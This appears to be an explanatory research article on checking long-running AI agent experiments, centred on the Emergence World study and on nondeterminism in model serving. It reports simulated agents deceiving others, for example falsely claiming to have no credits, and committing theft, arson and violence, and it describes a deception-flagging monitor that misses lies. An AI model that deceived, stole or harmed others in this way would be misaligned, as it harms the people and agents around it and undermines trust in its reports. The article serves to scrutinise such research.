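# Replicating long-running AI agent experiments when models change and outputs vary

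## What a long-running agent experiment is, and five ways to check one

In a long-running agent experiment, researchers place a group of AI agents in a shared environment, leave them to act for hours, days or weeks, and report what the group did. An agent is a large language model that a program calls repeatedly, with instructions, a memory and tools for acting. Researchers run these experiments to look for emergent behaviour. These are patterns, such as a division of labour or a collapse of cooperation, that arise as the agents interact over time and that nobody wrote into the instructions.

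Other groups can seldom simply repeat a long-running agent experiment. A model can give different answers to the same request, companies replace the models they host, the agents' environment may include live news or weather, and the published records are often incomplete. How far an outsider can still test a result depends on the kind of claim and on which of several different checks they use.

### One turn of the loop

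In an invented example, ten agents in a village share a store of 120 meals that is never refilled. The store would last twelve days if each agent ate one meal a day, but it runs out on day 6.

At noon on day 3, the harness, which is the software around the model, starts agent 7's turn. It assembles a prompt from the standing instructions (you live in a village with nine others, you may take meals, talk and vote), a few entries from the agent's memory (agent 2 took three meals yesterday) and a new observation (the store holds 71 meals), then sends it to the model. The model returns text that includes a request to use a tool, in this case a function that withdraws two meals. The harness checks that the rules allow the request and runs the function. The store falls to 69 meals, the harness adds a line to agent 7's memory, and the turn ends. Agent 8's turn starts a moment later, and its prompt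 lists 69 meals in the store.

The model keeps nothing between turns. Anything that persists is in the memory files or the state of the world, and the harness selects which parts go back into each prompt. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) described an early and influential way of doing this. Its harness scored every stored memory for recency (a score that decays by half a percent per game hour since the last retrieval), importance (a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gave when the memory was created) and relevance to the current situation. It put the three scores on a common scale, added them, and filled the prompt with the top-ranked memories that fitted. A different phrase in one memory can therefore change which memories the harness retrieves later and what the agent does next.

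Written out, a turn has three steps:

    prompt = harness(state of the world, agent's memory)
    response = random draw from model(prompt)
    new state and memory = environment(old state and memory, response, outside events)

A run is the sequence of such turns from the starting state to the end. If the harness wakes each villager every half hour, there are 480 turns a day and 2,880 by the end of day 6. At three model calls per turn, that is 8,640 responses, and each can change later prompts. For example, if one agent takes two meals on day 1 instead of one, a neighbour's memory records that others take extra, and this affects the neighbour's later requests.

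### From Smallville to multi-day worlds

Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville and ran 25 agents in it for two days of game time. The run took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. They gave one agent the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. By the end, twelve others had heard about it, and five came.

A year later the company Altera published *Project Sid* (2024), which put between 10 and more than 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft, in runs of 20 minutes to about four hours. The company averaged three simulations for its results on how agents divide up jobs, and used four per condition for those on taxation. The results on culture and religion come from a single simulation of 500 agents, because the larger worlds overloaded the game server.

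Runs have since become longer. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran worlds of ten agents for 15 days. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes another study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which six agents each had their own virtual machine, with identity and memory stored in persistent text files. Most published findings of this kind still rest on one run, according to Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They started the same world of fifty agents ten times, for a total of about 700 hours on 32 high-end graphics processors. Few groups have enough hardware to repeat runs on that scale.

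### What determines a run

A paper usually reports its prompts, but they determine only part of the outcome. The outcome also depends on the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the serving stack (the hardware and software that run those weights) and sampling, the partly random choice of each next word or word fragment. Alisch and colleagues held the weights and the serving software fixed. They used a model whose weights anyone can download, and identified both the weights and the software by digest, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. They could not have done this with a hosted commercial model, which providers identify by name and may update without notice. They set no random seeds, so the sampling was free to vary. Their ten worlds began with identical personas, memories and schedules, and diverged only because of the random draws and the resulting shifts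 in the timing of turns.

The harness, which includes the memory rules, the tool code, the order in which agents wake and the parser that turns the model's text into an action, can affect an experiment's results. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports tests of agents on two financial tasks. When the parser could not find a permitted decision in the model's text, the program entered the last label on the task's list, and the logs do not separate these defaults from the model's own decisions. Similarly, a village harness that read every garbled reply as "take one meal" could help empty the store even if no agent had asked for a meal. Design choices also affect how agents behave. When Alisch and colleagues removed two of the three channels through which their agents could communicate, the agents formed larger cliques and more lasting pairs.

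The experiment includes the environment's starting state, the answers its tools return, any live data that flows in, and internal variables that no agent sees. It also includes people's actions during the run. In Smallville, a user could set a stove to "burning", or address an agent as its "inner voice", which made the agent more likely to treat the message as an order. An operator who restarts a crashed villager on day 4 has also changed the run. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) lists several of the same sources of variation, including sampling, model updates, tool interactions and infrastructure drift, and adds the structure of the execution.

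### Five checks

Suppose the researchers who ran the village report that the store ran out on day 6 because the agents each took more than one meal a day. An outsider could check this in the following ways.

| Check | What the checker needs | What success would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis: recompute the claim from the original log | The time-ordered record of prompts, responses, tool calls and changes of state, with the definition of each measure | The recorded withdrawals add up to 120 meals by day 6 | Whether the log is complete and genuine, and whether the store would run out again |
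| Replay: feed the recorded responses back through the harness | The log, the harness code and the starting state | These responses, in this harness, do empty the store on day 6 | Whether the model would produce such responses again |
| Exact re-execution: have the model generate the same outputs, token for token | Everything that fed the run, including weights, serving stack, random draws and outside events | The stated inputs do lead to the reported history | Whether other random draws would have led elsewhere |
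| Re-run: repeat the protocol with fresh randomness | The same model, harness and starting state, and a budget for several runs | How often, and how soon, the store runs out in this set-up | Whether the result depends on this model, wording or village |
| Replication under changed conditions: vary the model, wording or settings | A protocol clear enough to rebuild | The result survives the changes that the checker made | What other changes would do |

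Re-analysis takes the least work of these checks and can still overturn a finding. Someone rereading the log might find that a bug had deducted 70 of the 120 meals from the store for failed requests. The ten agents would then have taken only 50 meals in six days, less than one a day each. The store would still have run out on day 6, but the stated cause would be wrong. Re-analysis can also show that a result depends on a definition. Alisch and colleagues counted a pair of agents as "sustained" after seven consecutive hours of contact, then recomputed their figures for thresholds from four to ten hours. Their finding that particular pairs recur across worlds held at thresholds of five hours or more, but not at four.

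A replay does not call the model at all, so it tests the harness and the environment, and it often turns up inputs that nobody had listed. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 recorded failures from AppWorld, a test environment for agents that use tools. With the declared settings restored, 42 matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test verdicts. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. They also found four cases in which the stored data differed although the outputs and verdicts agreed, so a matching ending is weak evidence that the path matched. *Repair or Resample* (2026) takes the same view of failures that recur on replay, and its replay procedure halts as soon as a request is missing, out of order or different from the record. If agent 7's prompt on day 3 shows 70 meals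 where the log has 71, the village replay should stop there and not run on to an empty store. (Usage varies: Khatchadourian applies "replay" to any repeated execution under stated conditions, including those in which the model answers afresh.)

Exact re-execution is the most demanding check, and it is easy to overrate. A fixed seed does not guarantee it because, as Khatchadourian notes, neither a remote service nor a local installation is certain to repeat its outputs exactly. When it succeeds, it is strong evidence that the log is genuine and the list of inputs is complete. It also lets a checker change a single response on day 2 and see what follows. But repeating one run exactly gives no information about how other runs would turn out.

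Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) writes in *NovaFabric*, a technical report on software that records agent runs, that "'Run it again' is a new experiment, not a reproduction." That is a problem for anyone who wants to recover a particular run, but a new experiment is what a checker needs to learn what usually happens, provided they decide beforehand what has to recur. It might be an empty store at any time before day 12, an empty store on day 6, or the same three agents taking most of the food. The choice can determine whether the replication succeeds. In one of Khatchadourian's tasks, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three trials on 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. The problem is older than language models. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) described methods for testing whether two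 simulations produce the same results, which they called alignment or "docking".

Repeating an experiment under different conditions tests how widely its finding holds. In an experiment by Alisch and colleagues, agents without a goal soon stopped talking to most of the others and kept up sustained contact with an average of 3.2 partners. That average was 2.6 when Llama 4 Scout replaced the original model, 23 out of a possible 49 with GLM-4.5-Air, and 39 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The last two figures are rough because each comes from a single world, but they are far too high to support a general claim that AI agents settle into a few close pairs.

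### "This happened" and "this model does this"

"The store ran out on day 6" is a claim about one run, and the log can settle it. A hundred further runs in which the store lasted would not refute it. "Agents on this model exhaust a shared store" is a claim about a tendency, which only further runs can test. A perfect log, replay, or re-execution of a single run cannot establish it, because each gives information about only that run. Papers move from the first claim to the second by changing tense, from "the agents exhausted the store" to "agents exhaust the store".

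The ten worlds of Alisch and colleagues show why the difference matters. Fifty agents make 1,225 possible pairs. In an average world, about 81 of these became sustained pairs, and a researcher with only that world could have published an accurate list of them. But 370 pairs formed in only one world, which comes to 37 per world, or nearly half of the list. In all ten worlds, agents narrowed from broad contact to a few partners. Another 23 pairs formed in four or more worlds, where about 12 would be expected if every agent had kept its number of partners but drawn them at random. A researcher with one world couldn't tell the accidents, the regularities and the faint preferences apart. Even five worlds were too few to detect the excess of recurring pairs. In ten worlds run on Llama 4 Scout, no pair formed in four or more worlds, so even a well-supported tendency can be claimed only for one combination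 of model, personas and harness until someone shows that it holds for others.

The only general claim a single run can support is that something is possible. *Project Sid* is evidence that talk of a mock religion can spread among 500 agents after researchers plant 20 priests with a strong motivation to convert others, but it doesn't show how often that would happen. Park and colleagues ran into the same limit when they wanted to know what each part of their agents' memory contributed. They interviewed agents from the end of one run with parts of the memory switched off, rather than re-simulating the town for each version, because the runs would have diverged and become hard to compare. This isolates the effect of memory on the answers, but it doesn't show what the town would have done if its agents had lacked those parts from the start.

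Some researchers would question whether to ask for repetition. In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue that unpredictability in agent societies should be embraced rather than controlled. That is a fair objection to anyone who expects the store to run out on day 6 every time. A study still needs several runs, though, because "the outcome is unpredictable" is a claim about a tendency, and a single run has only one outcome.

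## A 15-day experiment and what its release lets outsiders check

The New York company Emergence AI announced the results of its Emergence World study in May 2026, and the press in several countries reported them. In June the company published a paper in which it promised to release the prompts, settings and logs. The study includes claims about what happened in particular worlds and how particular models behave, so it shows how far outsiders can check a large commercial experiment.

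### Five copies of one town

Akkil and colleagues built a virtual town with more than 40 locations and ten AI agents, each with a name and a role such as agent scientist, conflict mediator or resource strategist. They ran five copies of the town. One ran entirely on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, one on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and one on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, the mixed world, three agents used Grok, three used Gemini, two used Claude and two used GPT-5-mini.

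The agents had more than 120 tools, many of which worked only in a specific place. For example, an agent had to walk to the town hall to vote. The town followed New York's time and weather, and agents could read live news and search the internet. Each agent constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could get more by stealing them or by pitching its achievements to the other agents, who voted on who deserved a grant.

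The prompts gave reasons both for and against crime. Agents read in them that they could restore their "influence" by punching or intimidating others, and that physical violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's role description recommended "physical confrontations". The arson tool came with a warning that it was for characters driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos". All five worlds had the same text, so the text alone cannot explain why they differed, but it probably affected the amount of crime in all of them. Blander prompts might have produced different totals and perhaps a different ranking.

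### What happened

The crime counts below come from the post in which Akkil and colleagues announced the results, and the constitutional changes from their paper.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 |
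| Grok | 0 of 10 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 0 |

In the Claude world, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues call this rubber-stamping, but the voting rule may have contributed. A proposal passed automatically once seven of the ten agents supported it, including the proposer, so it needed six more votes. Proposals averaged 5.7 votes. If voting closed as soon as a proposal passed, up to three opponents could have missed the chance to vote. This can't be the whole explanation, because approval in the Gemini world was between 55% and 85% under the same rule. Time-stamped vote records would show how much dissent the rule hid.

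The deaths in the GPT-5-mini world also have more than one possible explanation. Akkil and colleagues attribute them to the agents failing to take the actions they needed to survive, and Angelo (2026) wrote in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* that the agents "forgot to prioritize their own survival". But the harness accepted only tool calls and discarded any other text, and an agent could recharge only at home and only if it had credits. Agents that tried to recharge in the wrong place would have died just like agents that never tried. With a log of failed calls, outsiders could tell whether the agents misjudged their priorities or misunderstood a tool.

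### The evidence for "normative drift"

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, an effect they call normative drift. As evidence, they compare the share of each model's actions that were violations in its own world with the share in the mixed one. Grok's share fell from 4.6% to 0.4% and Gemini's from 5.3% to 4.2%, while GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.4% to 0.5% and Claude's from zero to 0.04%.

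The Claude figure attracted the most attention, and it rests on three actions out of 8,168. One agent, Kade, committed all three on day 10, threatening an agent called Flora once and stealing from it twice. Flora had twice burned down both Kade's home and the library. In the all-Claude world, Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions. At Kade's mixed-world rate, one would expect 1.3 violations in that many actions, and if actions were independent, there would be none about a quarter of the time. The other nine agents in the all-Claude world also committed no violations, which strengthens the contrast, but the whole increase still comes from one agent in one quarrel. This shows that a Claude agent can retaliate when provoked, but it doesn't show how often one would, or that Kade had absorbed its neighbours' norms.

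The fall in Grok's violation rate is a much larger effect. At the Grok world's rate, the three Grok agents would have committed about 105 violations in their 2,277 actions in the mixed world, but they committed ten. Akkil and colleagues attribute the fall to the restraining influence of a "low-violation majority", although elsewhere they call the same population a "high-violation majority". The first description fits their figures better, since two agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. But the crimes in the Grok world came in chains of retaliation, so a single early punch can lead to dozens of others, and a difference between two runs may depend on whether an agent happened to throw one.

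Flora and Mira both ran on Gemini, and Akkil and colleagues conclude that violation rates follow the model and not the role. They point out that Grok committed violations in 3.6% of actions when it played Kade's role in the Grok world. However, Anchor, the third Gemini agent in the mixed world, committed only three violations, against 114 for Flora and 102 for Mira. Anchor was the conflict mediator, and its role description recommended physical confrontation. One run cannot separate the effects of the model, the role and the history between the agents.

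### Trying the five checks

Outsiders need the logs to re-analyse the experiment. In the June paper, Akkil and colleagues promised anonymised logs of the runs they reported, along with the raw records of votes, proposals and tool calls. In mid-June the project's GitHub page had agent profiles, a tool catalogue, the constitution, definitions of the measures and descriptions of the software, but it listed the tool-call data as "Coming Soon". It also listed the paper as still to come more than a week after the paper had appeared, so the page may have been out of date. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a later data release or a revised paper.

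With the logs, an outsider could recompute the deaths, crimes, votes and violation rates. They could also test Akkil's claim, in an interview for Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), that an agent which receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. Without the logs, a reader can only compare the published numbers with one another, but even that reveals apparent discrepancies. Akkil and colleagues write that the Grok population died within four days, but their daily table of suspected violations has entries for that world on six dates, from 29 March to 3 April. They attribute 56 arsons to Flora in one place and 28, half as many, in another. Perhaps one figure includes failed attempts or counts each fire twice, but a reader would need the event records to check.

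Outsiders cannot replay the experiment through the harness because the GitHub page listed no simulation code and the agents run on the company's internal framework. The page did have links labelled "Replay", which play back the five worlds in a browser. These are useful for looking up an incident, but they show what the system recorded and do not test whether the harness handled the incident correctly.

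Even the company could not expect to reproduce the run exactly. Akkil and colleagues used hosted models at the vendors' default temperature, identified them by undated names such as "gpt-5-mini", and included live news and weather in the prompts. They acknowledge that vendors may retire the models, and promise to name the closest successor if that happens. The run also depended on four hidden agents that maintained the town. One carried out the town hall's decisions, one wrote a daily newspaper, and two reviewed blog posts and code. Akkil and colleagues describe these as language-model agents too, but list models only for the ten residents.

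An outsider who wanted to re-run the experiment would have to rebuild the harness from its description. The company could re-run it much more easily, and the platform would also let it switch off the live feeds. For outsiders, the most practical check is to replicate the experiment under changed conditions, because the paper prints the prompt template, the ten role descriptions, the original constitution and the warnings on the crime tools. The licence permits non-commercial research. Someone could use these materials to build a smaller town, remove the line that links punching to influence, and see whether the Gemini agents still commit crimes.

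The company's second season will use newer models from the same four vendors. If the new Grok world survives, the reason could be the newer model or ordinary variation between runs, and one more run per world will not be enough to tell which.

### One "representative" run per world

Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration several times, and that the numbers varied but the "qualitative macro-behavior" of each world was consistent. They report one representative run per world, but do not give the number of runs or explain how they chose the representative ones. All five reported worlds share the same calendar dates, which suggests they may have used a single batch of simultaneous runs instead of picking the most striking run for each model, but the paper does not confirm this.

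The claim of consistency matters most to anyone who wants to know how these models behave, but the promised release would not let anyone test it, because it covers only the representative runs. "Consistent" could mean that the Claude world had no crime in any run, or only that it was always the calmest. It is also unclear whether Claude agents stole in every mixed world or only in the one where Flora burned down Kade's home. A short table of survivors and crimes for each unreported run would resolve most of this.

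Akkil and colleagues also applied their qualitative labels loosely. They assigned them by hand, using a written rubric that counts a world as collapsed if fewer than half of its agents are still operating before the 15 days are up. The Grok, GPT-5-mini and mixed worlds all meet that definition, the last with three survivors, but only the Grok world is labeled a collapse. The GPT-5-mini world is labeled dysfunction without governance, a category the rubric reserves for worlds with an intact population, and the mixed world is described as complex. If labels can depart this far from the rubric within one set of runs, matching labels are weak evidence that several runs turned out alike. The authors plan to have a language model apply the rubric and to report how well it agrees with them.

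### Checking accusations of lying against the ledger

Akkil and colleagues used the raw records to count lies, which the list of crime tools does not cover. They gave all 70,489 logged actions from the five worlds to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in batches of 50, and asked it to flag deception. They then compared each flag with the town's records. The credit ledger lists every transfer, theft and reward, and some tool responses include the agent's balance. A lie was confirmed if, for example, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits and would soon shut down while the ledger showed that it had 15.

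| World | Flags for deception | Confirmed | Declared experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The records confirmed 39 of the 81 flags. Some of the false alarms were truthful statements, such as an agent's accurate reports of a theft and an arson, which the classifier had flagged as fabrication. In the 11 declared experiments, Claude agents spread false statements to see how others would react, and the authors left open whether these count as violations. The check also weakened accusations of vote buying and bribery. The Grok world contained about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but across all five worlds the records confirmed only two completed vote trades, one of them later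 refunded, and no completed bribes.

The audit also found that the Claude world, which had no crimes, had the most confirmed lies. This ranking needs some care because one false plea to five neighbours counts as five lies, and the 29 Claude flags come from only about six episodes. The Claude world also lasted much longer than the Grok world. The Claude world had about 1.2 confirmed lies per day, compared with about 1.0 in the Grok world.

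Outsiders could use the ledger to find false alarms, but not lies that the classifier missed. When a request to the classifier failed, the program marked the whole batch as innocent, which affected up to 200 actions in each of the Claude and Grok worlds. The classifier saw at most 300 characters of each action's details, and it belongs to the same model family as the agents in the Gemini world. Akkil and colleagues also write that they explicitly prohibited deception and hoarding, and Euronews (2026) reported this too. But the prompts, constitution and tool descriptions printed in the paper forbid only violence, theft and arson, and the paper defines these "soft violations" as actions that break no explicit rule. Outsiders could spot this contradiction because the company published its prompts, but they cannot repeat the audit until it publishes the ledger.

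### 237, 352 or 600 crimes

For the mixed world, the May post reports 352 crimes and the June paper reports 237 violations. The press repeated the higher figure. Huxiu's *让5个AI文明自己活15天* (2026), a Chinese article about five AI civilisations left to live for 15 days, gives 352, and heise's *Research simulation* gives "over 350". The paper also contains a third figure, 600, which is the classifier's total before any checking and includes failed attempts, suspected lies and diary-like entries in which an agent recalled a theft.

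Akkil and colleagues do not explain the difference between 352 and 237. It may be due to intimidation, which the project's GitHub page counts as a crime, while the paper's definition covers only punches, thefts and arson. But the 237 includes at least one intimidation, Kade's threat to Flora, so Akkil and colleagues did not apply that definition strictly. Failed attempts could also explain the difference, since the paper excludes them and Huxiu includes dozens of failed thefts in its breakdown of the Grok world's 183 crimes. The two figures could even come from different runs, although both publications describe their runs as representative. Any of these explanations would be easy to test with the event log.

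The choice of measure also affects the shape of the curves. alphai.cz (2026) described the company's chart of the Grok world as two quiet days followed by an exponential jump on the third. The classifier's daily counts for the same world show no such jump: 51 suspected violations on the first date, then 93, 100, 71, 84 and 15. In their post, Akkil and colleagues argued that agent societies hit "tipping points" and that monitoring them and stepping in may be too slow. In the paper, the authors are more hopeful, writing that the worlds diverged visibly within the first week, so early warning looks feasible.

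### Caveats and headlines

Akkil and colleagues state that they did not design the study to rank models. They present their observations as illustrations of what the platform can reveal and caution readers against treating them as causal claims about the models. They also note that they used cheaper models rather than each vendor's best. The May post included a shorter warning against causal claims and mentioned the representative run.

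These caveats rarely reached the headlines. Angelo's headline called Claude "the safest" and declared Grok extinct, and the article does not mention that each world's figures come from a single run. Live Science's September article, *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, did ask in its headline whether agents would do the same in the real world. But according to the article, the researchers said the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. In the Grok world, however, the first punch came within hours, and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. A forum post was titled *AI agents inevitably commit crimes in simulated worlds*, although the agents in the Claude world committed none. In November, Yetman (2026) suggested in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* that commercial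 models might also be prone to ignore other limits, such as rules on pornographic material, a possibility the study did not test.

The company contributed to this. In the May post, Akkil and colleagues suggested, based on the Gemini world, that agents optimised for creativity may be "structurally predisposed" to instability. When Mira, one of the Gemini agents in the mixed world, cast the deciding vote for its own removal, the company called it the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate", a description Verdict quoted. A log could confirm that this happened, but it is a single event. The paper is worded more carefully, though not throughout. In defining the crime measure, Akkil and colleagues make a causal claim about the models when they write that a high count under identical rules shows a propensity "attributable to the model".

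### The case for long, live worlds

Akkil and colleagues compare ordinary tests of agents to exams, in which each agent gets a separate task in a clean setting and a score within hours. They argue that companies will leave agents running for weeks among other vendors' agents, where small biases can build up and events that no operator planned can occur. A sealed simulation would leave those events out. Kokku, one of the authors, asked in Shaastra how a company would know, six months from now, whether its agents were drifting from their goals. The same article describes AI Village, a project in which 15 agents have worked with real computers and the internet for four hours a day over more than a year. Adam Binksmith, who co-founded the organisation behind it, compares it to an ecosystem that an anthropologist can study.

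This is a good argument for observing such worlds, since an hour-long test would miss something like Kade's feud with Flora, but a weaker one for using them to compare models. Akkil and colleagues accept that, with live feeds, they cannot cleanly trace behaviour to any one cause inside the town. They also did not compare live worlds with closed ones, so the study does not show that the news or the weather made any difference.

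The study has drawn little outside criticism. Within days of its release, the newsletter *AI Governance Lead* (2026) called it a real advance and listed its limits as the small number of agents, the engineered incentives, the randomness of the results and the lack of an independent audit. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment by early December 2026. Shorter runs might make that easier. If the worlds separate within the first week, as the authors report, a checker would learn more about the differences between models from two seven-day runs than from one 15-day run. But seven-day runs would end before Kade's thefts on day 10, so testing the claim about drift would still require several long runs.

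## Why the same request gives different outputs

Some of the variation in a model's answers is deliberate, because the serving software picks each word partly at random. Researchers can make the random choices repeatable with a seed or remove them by setting the temperature to zero. On most servers the answers still vary, because the arithmetic inside the model depends slightly on how many other requests the server is handling. Over thousands of calls, even a tiny chance of a different answer on each call makes an exact repeat unlikely.

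### Random draws and seeds

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities:

    p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, z_i is its score and T is the temperature. The sum covers all the tokens, so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose agent 7 in the invented village is about to write how many meals it is requesting. Only three tokens have a realistic chance of being chosen, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

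| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| two | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| three | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

At a temperature of 1, agent 7 asks for more than one meal about a third of the time, and at 0.5, about 13% of the time. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest score, and agent 7 would always ask for one meal.

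To choose at random, the software can draw a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it would pick "one" for any draw below 0.665, "two" for a draw between 0.665 and 0.910, and "three" for anything higher. The draws come from a random-number generator, and the seed determines their sequence. If a particular seed gives 0.70 at this point, agent 7 asks for two meals, and will do so in every repeat with the same seed and scores.

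But the seed does not keep the scores the same. Small differences in the server's arithmetic can change them, which moves the boundaries between tokens. Moving a boundary from 0.6652 to 0.6653 would change the token for only one draw in 10,000, but a long run contains many draws.

### Rounding that depends on other people's requests

The same prompt often gives different text even at a temperature of zero, where the model does no random sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the cause to the order in which computers add numbers.

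Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it first subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A model computes its scores through very many such sums.

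Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model server would return exactly the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests. This contradicts a common explanation for why the order of additions changes between identical requests, which is that a graphics processor's many cores each add to a shared total as soon as they finish. The lab accepts that some programs work this way, but the operation involved, called an atomic add, is usually not used to compute a language model's output, because programmers have found ways to avoid it with little loss of speed. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results matched to the last bit, although the calculation used both rounding and many cores.

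Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and each user controls only their own request. The software changes how it computes sums depending on the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole sum from start to finish. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines their results.

The way numbers are split among cores can change their total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. A single core working from left to right gets 1,004, rounds it to 1,000, and does the same at each later step, so its total is 1,000. If two cores add two numbers each, one rounds 1,004 to 1,000 and the other gets 8. Their combined total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

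The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users cannot see or control. Most serving software lacks batch invariance, so a request's result can depend on the other requests in its batch. The problem also occurs on hardware other than graphics processors, and a private server does not solve it for multi-agent experiments. If fifty agents send requests at about the same time, the server batches their requests together, and small differences in timing change which requests share a batch.

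Servers also save their work on the beginning of a prompt so they can reuse it if the next prompt starts the same way. This is common with agents, whose prompts often open with the same instructions. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that this reuse also changes how the software groups its sums. Two identical prompts can therefore give different scores if the server still has the saved work for only one of them.

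Rounding errors are small, and at a temperature of zero they change a token only when the two highest scores are almost tied. To see how often that happens, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. By the end there were 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

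Xin and colleagues measured how often such differences change the final answer. They gave two open-weight models 1,319 school maths problems at a temperature of zero, sending them eight at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. The text changed with the load on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 for Qwen and 16 for Llama. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% under all three loads, so someone looking only at its scores would not have known that its text changed on more than half of the problems.

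### Serving software with repeatable outputs

To make a server batch-invariant, programmers must make it add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in a model that add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens). For attention, the usual software divides the earlier tokens into however many equal pieces will keep the cores busy. The new version fixes the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 tokens might become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

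The batch-invariant software was slower. On a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with improved attention code took 42.

The developers of SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a deterministic mode and a test that ran prompts 50 times in varying batches. One of the prompts gave as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode, but every prompt gave the same output each time in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode was 34% slower on average with the two faster of its three attention programs, and the developers recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

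SGLang's mode also works at temperatures above zero. The standard random draw can change with the batch even if the seed stays the same. The developers replaced it with one that computes a random number for each token directly from the request's seed, adds it to the token's score and picks the highest total. The same prompt and seed then always give the same text. Agent experiments often need a temperature above zero because researchers usually want agents to behave as they would in normal use.

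In 2025, SGLang's mode did not yet support models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, a design common among large open-weight models. The *Batch Invariance* page in the manual for vLLM, another popular serving program, now lists tested models that include DeepSeek-V3, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models and several in the Qwen3 series. vLLM's feature is still in beta, but it runs on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and vLLM also supports some of Huawei's Ascend chips. Users turn the feature on with a single setting.

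On large models spread over several graphics processors, repeatable serving can be much slower than the 2025 figures suggest. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode took between 1.6 and 6.3 times as long per token as its normal mode, depending on the load, and vLLM's took between 2.8 and 10.3 times as long. The highest figures come from servers overloaded with requests. Their own system, Detent, keeps the fast programs but stops the software from switching between them according to the batch. After some tuning for each type of traffic, it took between 1.01 and 1.22 times as long as normal mode. For experiments as large as the ten worlds that Alisch and colleagues ran, that difference could determine whether repeatable serving is affordable.

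Servers set up to give repeatable outputs can still give different ones. Xin and colleagues tested SGLang's seeded draws in batches where another request used a different sampling method, such as a temperature of zero, and the outputs changed in all 20 tests. A researcher could easily create this situation by running agents at a temperature of 1 while a second program on the same server, at a temperature of zero, classifies what the agents do. Results can also depend on hardware. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by monishver11, describes a vLLM test that sometimes failed on Nvidia's L4 chip with the batch-invariant setting turned on, although it passed on other hardware. The fault may be gone by now, since an earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* listed only newer Nvidia chips and the list has since grown. Even so, it makes sense to send a few hundred identical requests under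 varying load before relying on the setting.

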